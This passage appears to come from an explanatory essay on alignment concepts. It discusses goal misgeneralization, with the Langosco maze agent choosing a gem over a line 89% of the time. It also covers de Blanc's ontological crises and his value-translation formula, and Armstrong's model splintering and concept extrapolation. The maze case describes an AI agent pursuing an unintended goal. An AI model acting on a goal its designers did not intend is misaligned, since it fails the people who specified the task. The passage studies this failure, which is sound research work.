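We can say that a system pursued the wrong goal only if we know what the right one was. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines rather than gems. If the designer had never thought about which one the agent should collect, its choice wouldn't be a failure of goal or of capability.

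A similar gap appears when a system's model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the case where an agent's goal is defined in terms of one model of the world and the agent then replaces that model. For example, an agent might aim to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it models as four cells, and then discover that it has five.

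The proposed solution is to find a translation between the two models that lets each predict, as well as possible, what the agent will see and where its moves will lead in the other. The translation gives a probability $\phi(t \mid s)$ that new cell $s$ corresponds to old cell $t$, and the value of the new cell is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

In the corridor, each end matched the old end almost perfectly, so the right-hand end kept its value of 1. The new middle cell matched the old second cell with probability 0.503 and the old third cell with probability 0.496.

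The corridor is an easy case because the cell that mattered had an obvious counterpart. If the old third cell had instead been dangerous, with a value of −10, and the others had a value of 0, the new middle cell would get a value of −4.96. This roughly averages the values of two old cells and provides no evidence about whether the middle of the corridor is dangerous. Averaging the rules for two kinds of vehicle would be just as poor a guide to how a car should treat a school bus. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also leaves open a problem closer to that of unseen subclasses, in which people specify values for only some states and the agent has to extend them to the rest.

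Stuart Armstrong and others study this more general problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses "model splintering" for shifts in features or concepts as the world changes, and "concept extrapolation" for safely extending a concept from the context that defined it to a more general one. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places such changes on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes so deep that it is "really not clear what to do".

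Most unseen subclasses in the image benchmarks are near the repainted car on the continuum. People agree that a gorilla is an ape, so a network that calls it a butterfly has made an error, and researchers can investigate the cause. A new kind of joke may be much further along. If moderators disagree about whether it is abusive, researchers can find out which rule a classifier follows, but they can't yet say whether that rule is wrong. In CoinRun, one person's answer was enough because that person already knew that the coin was the goal.
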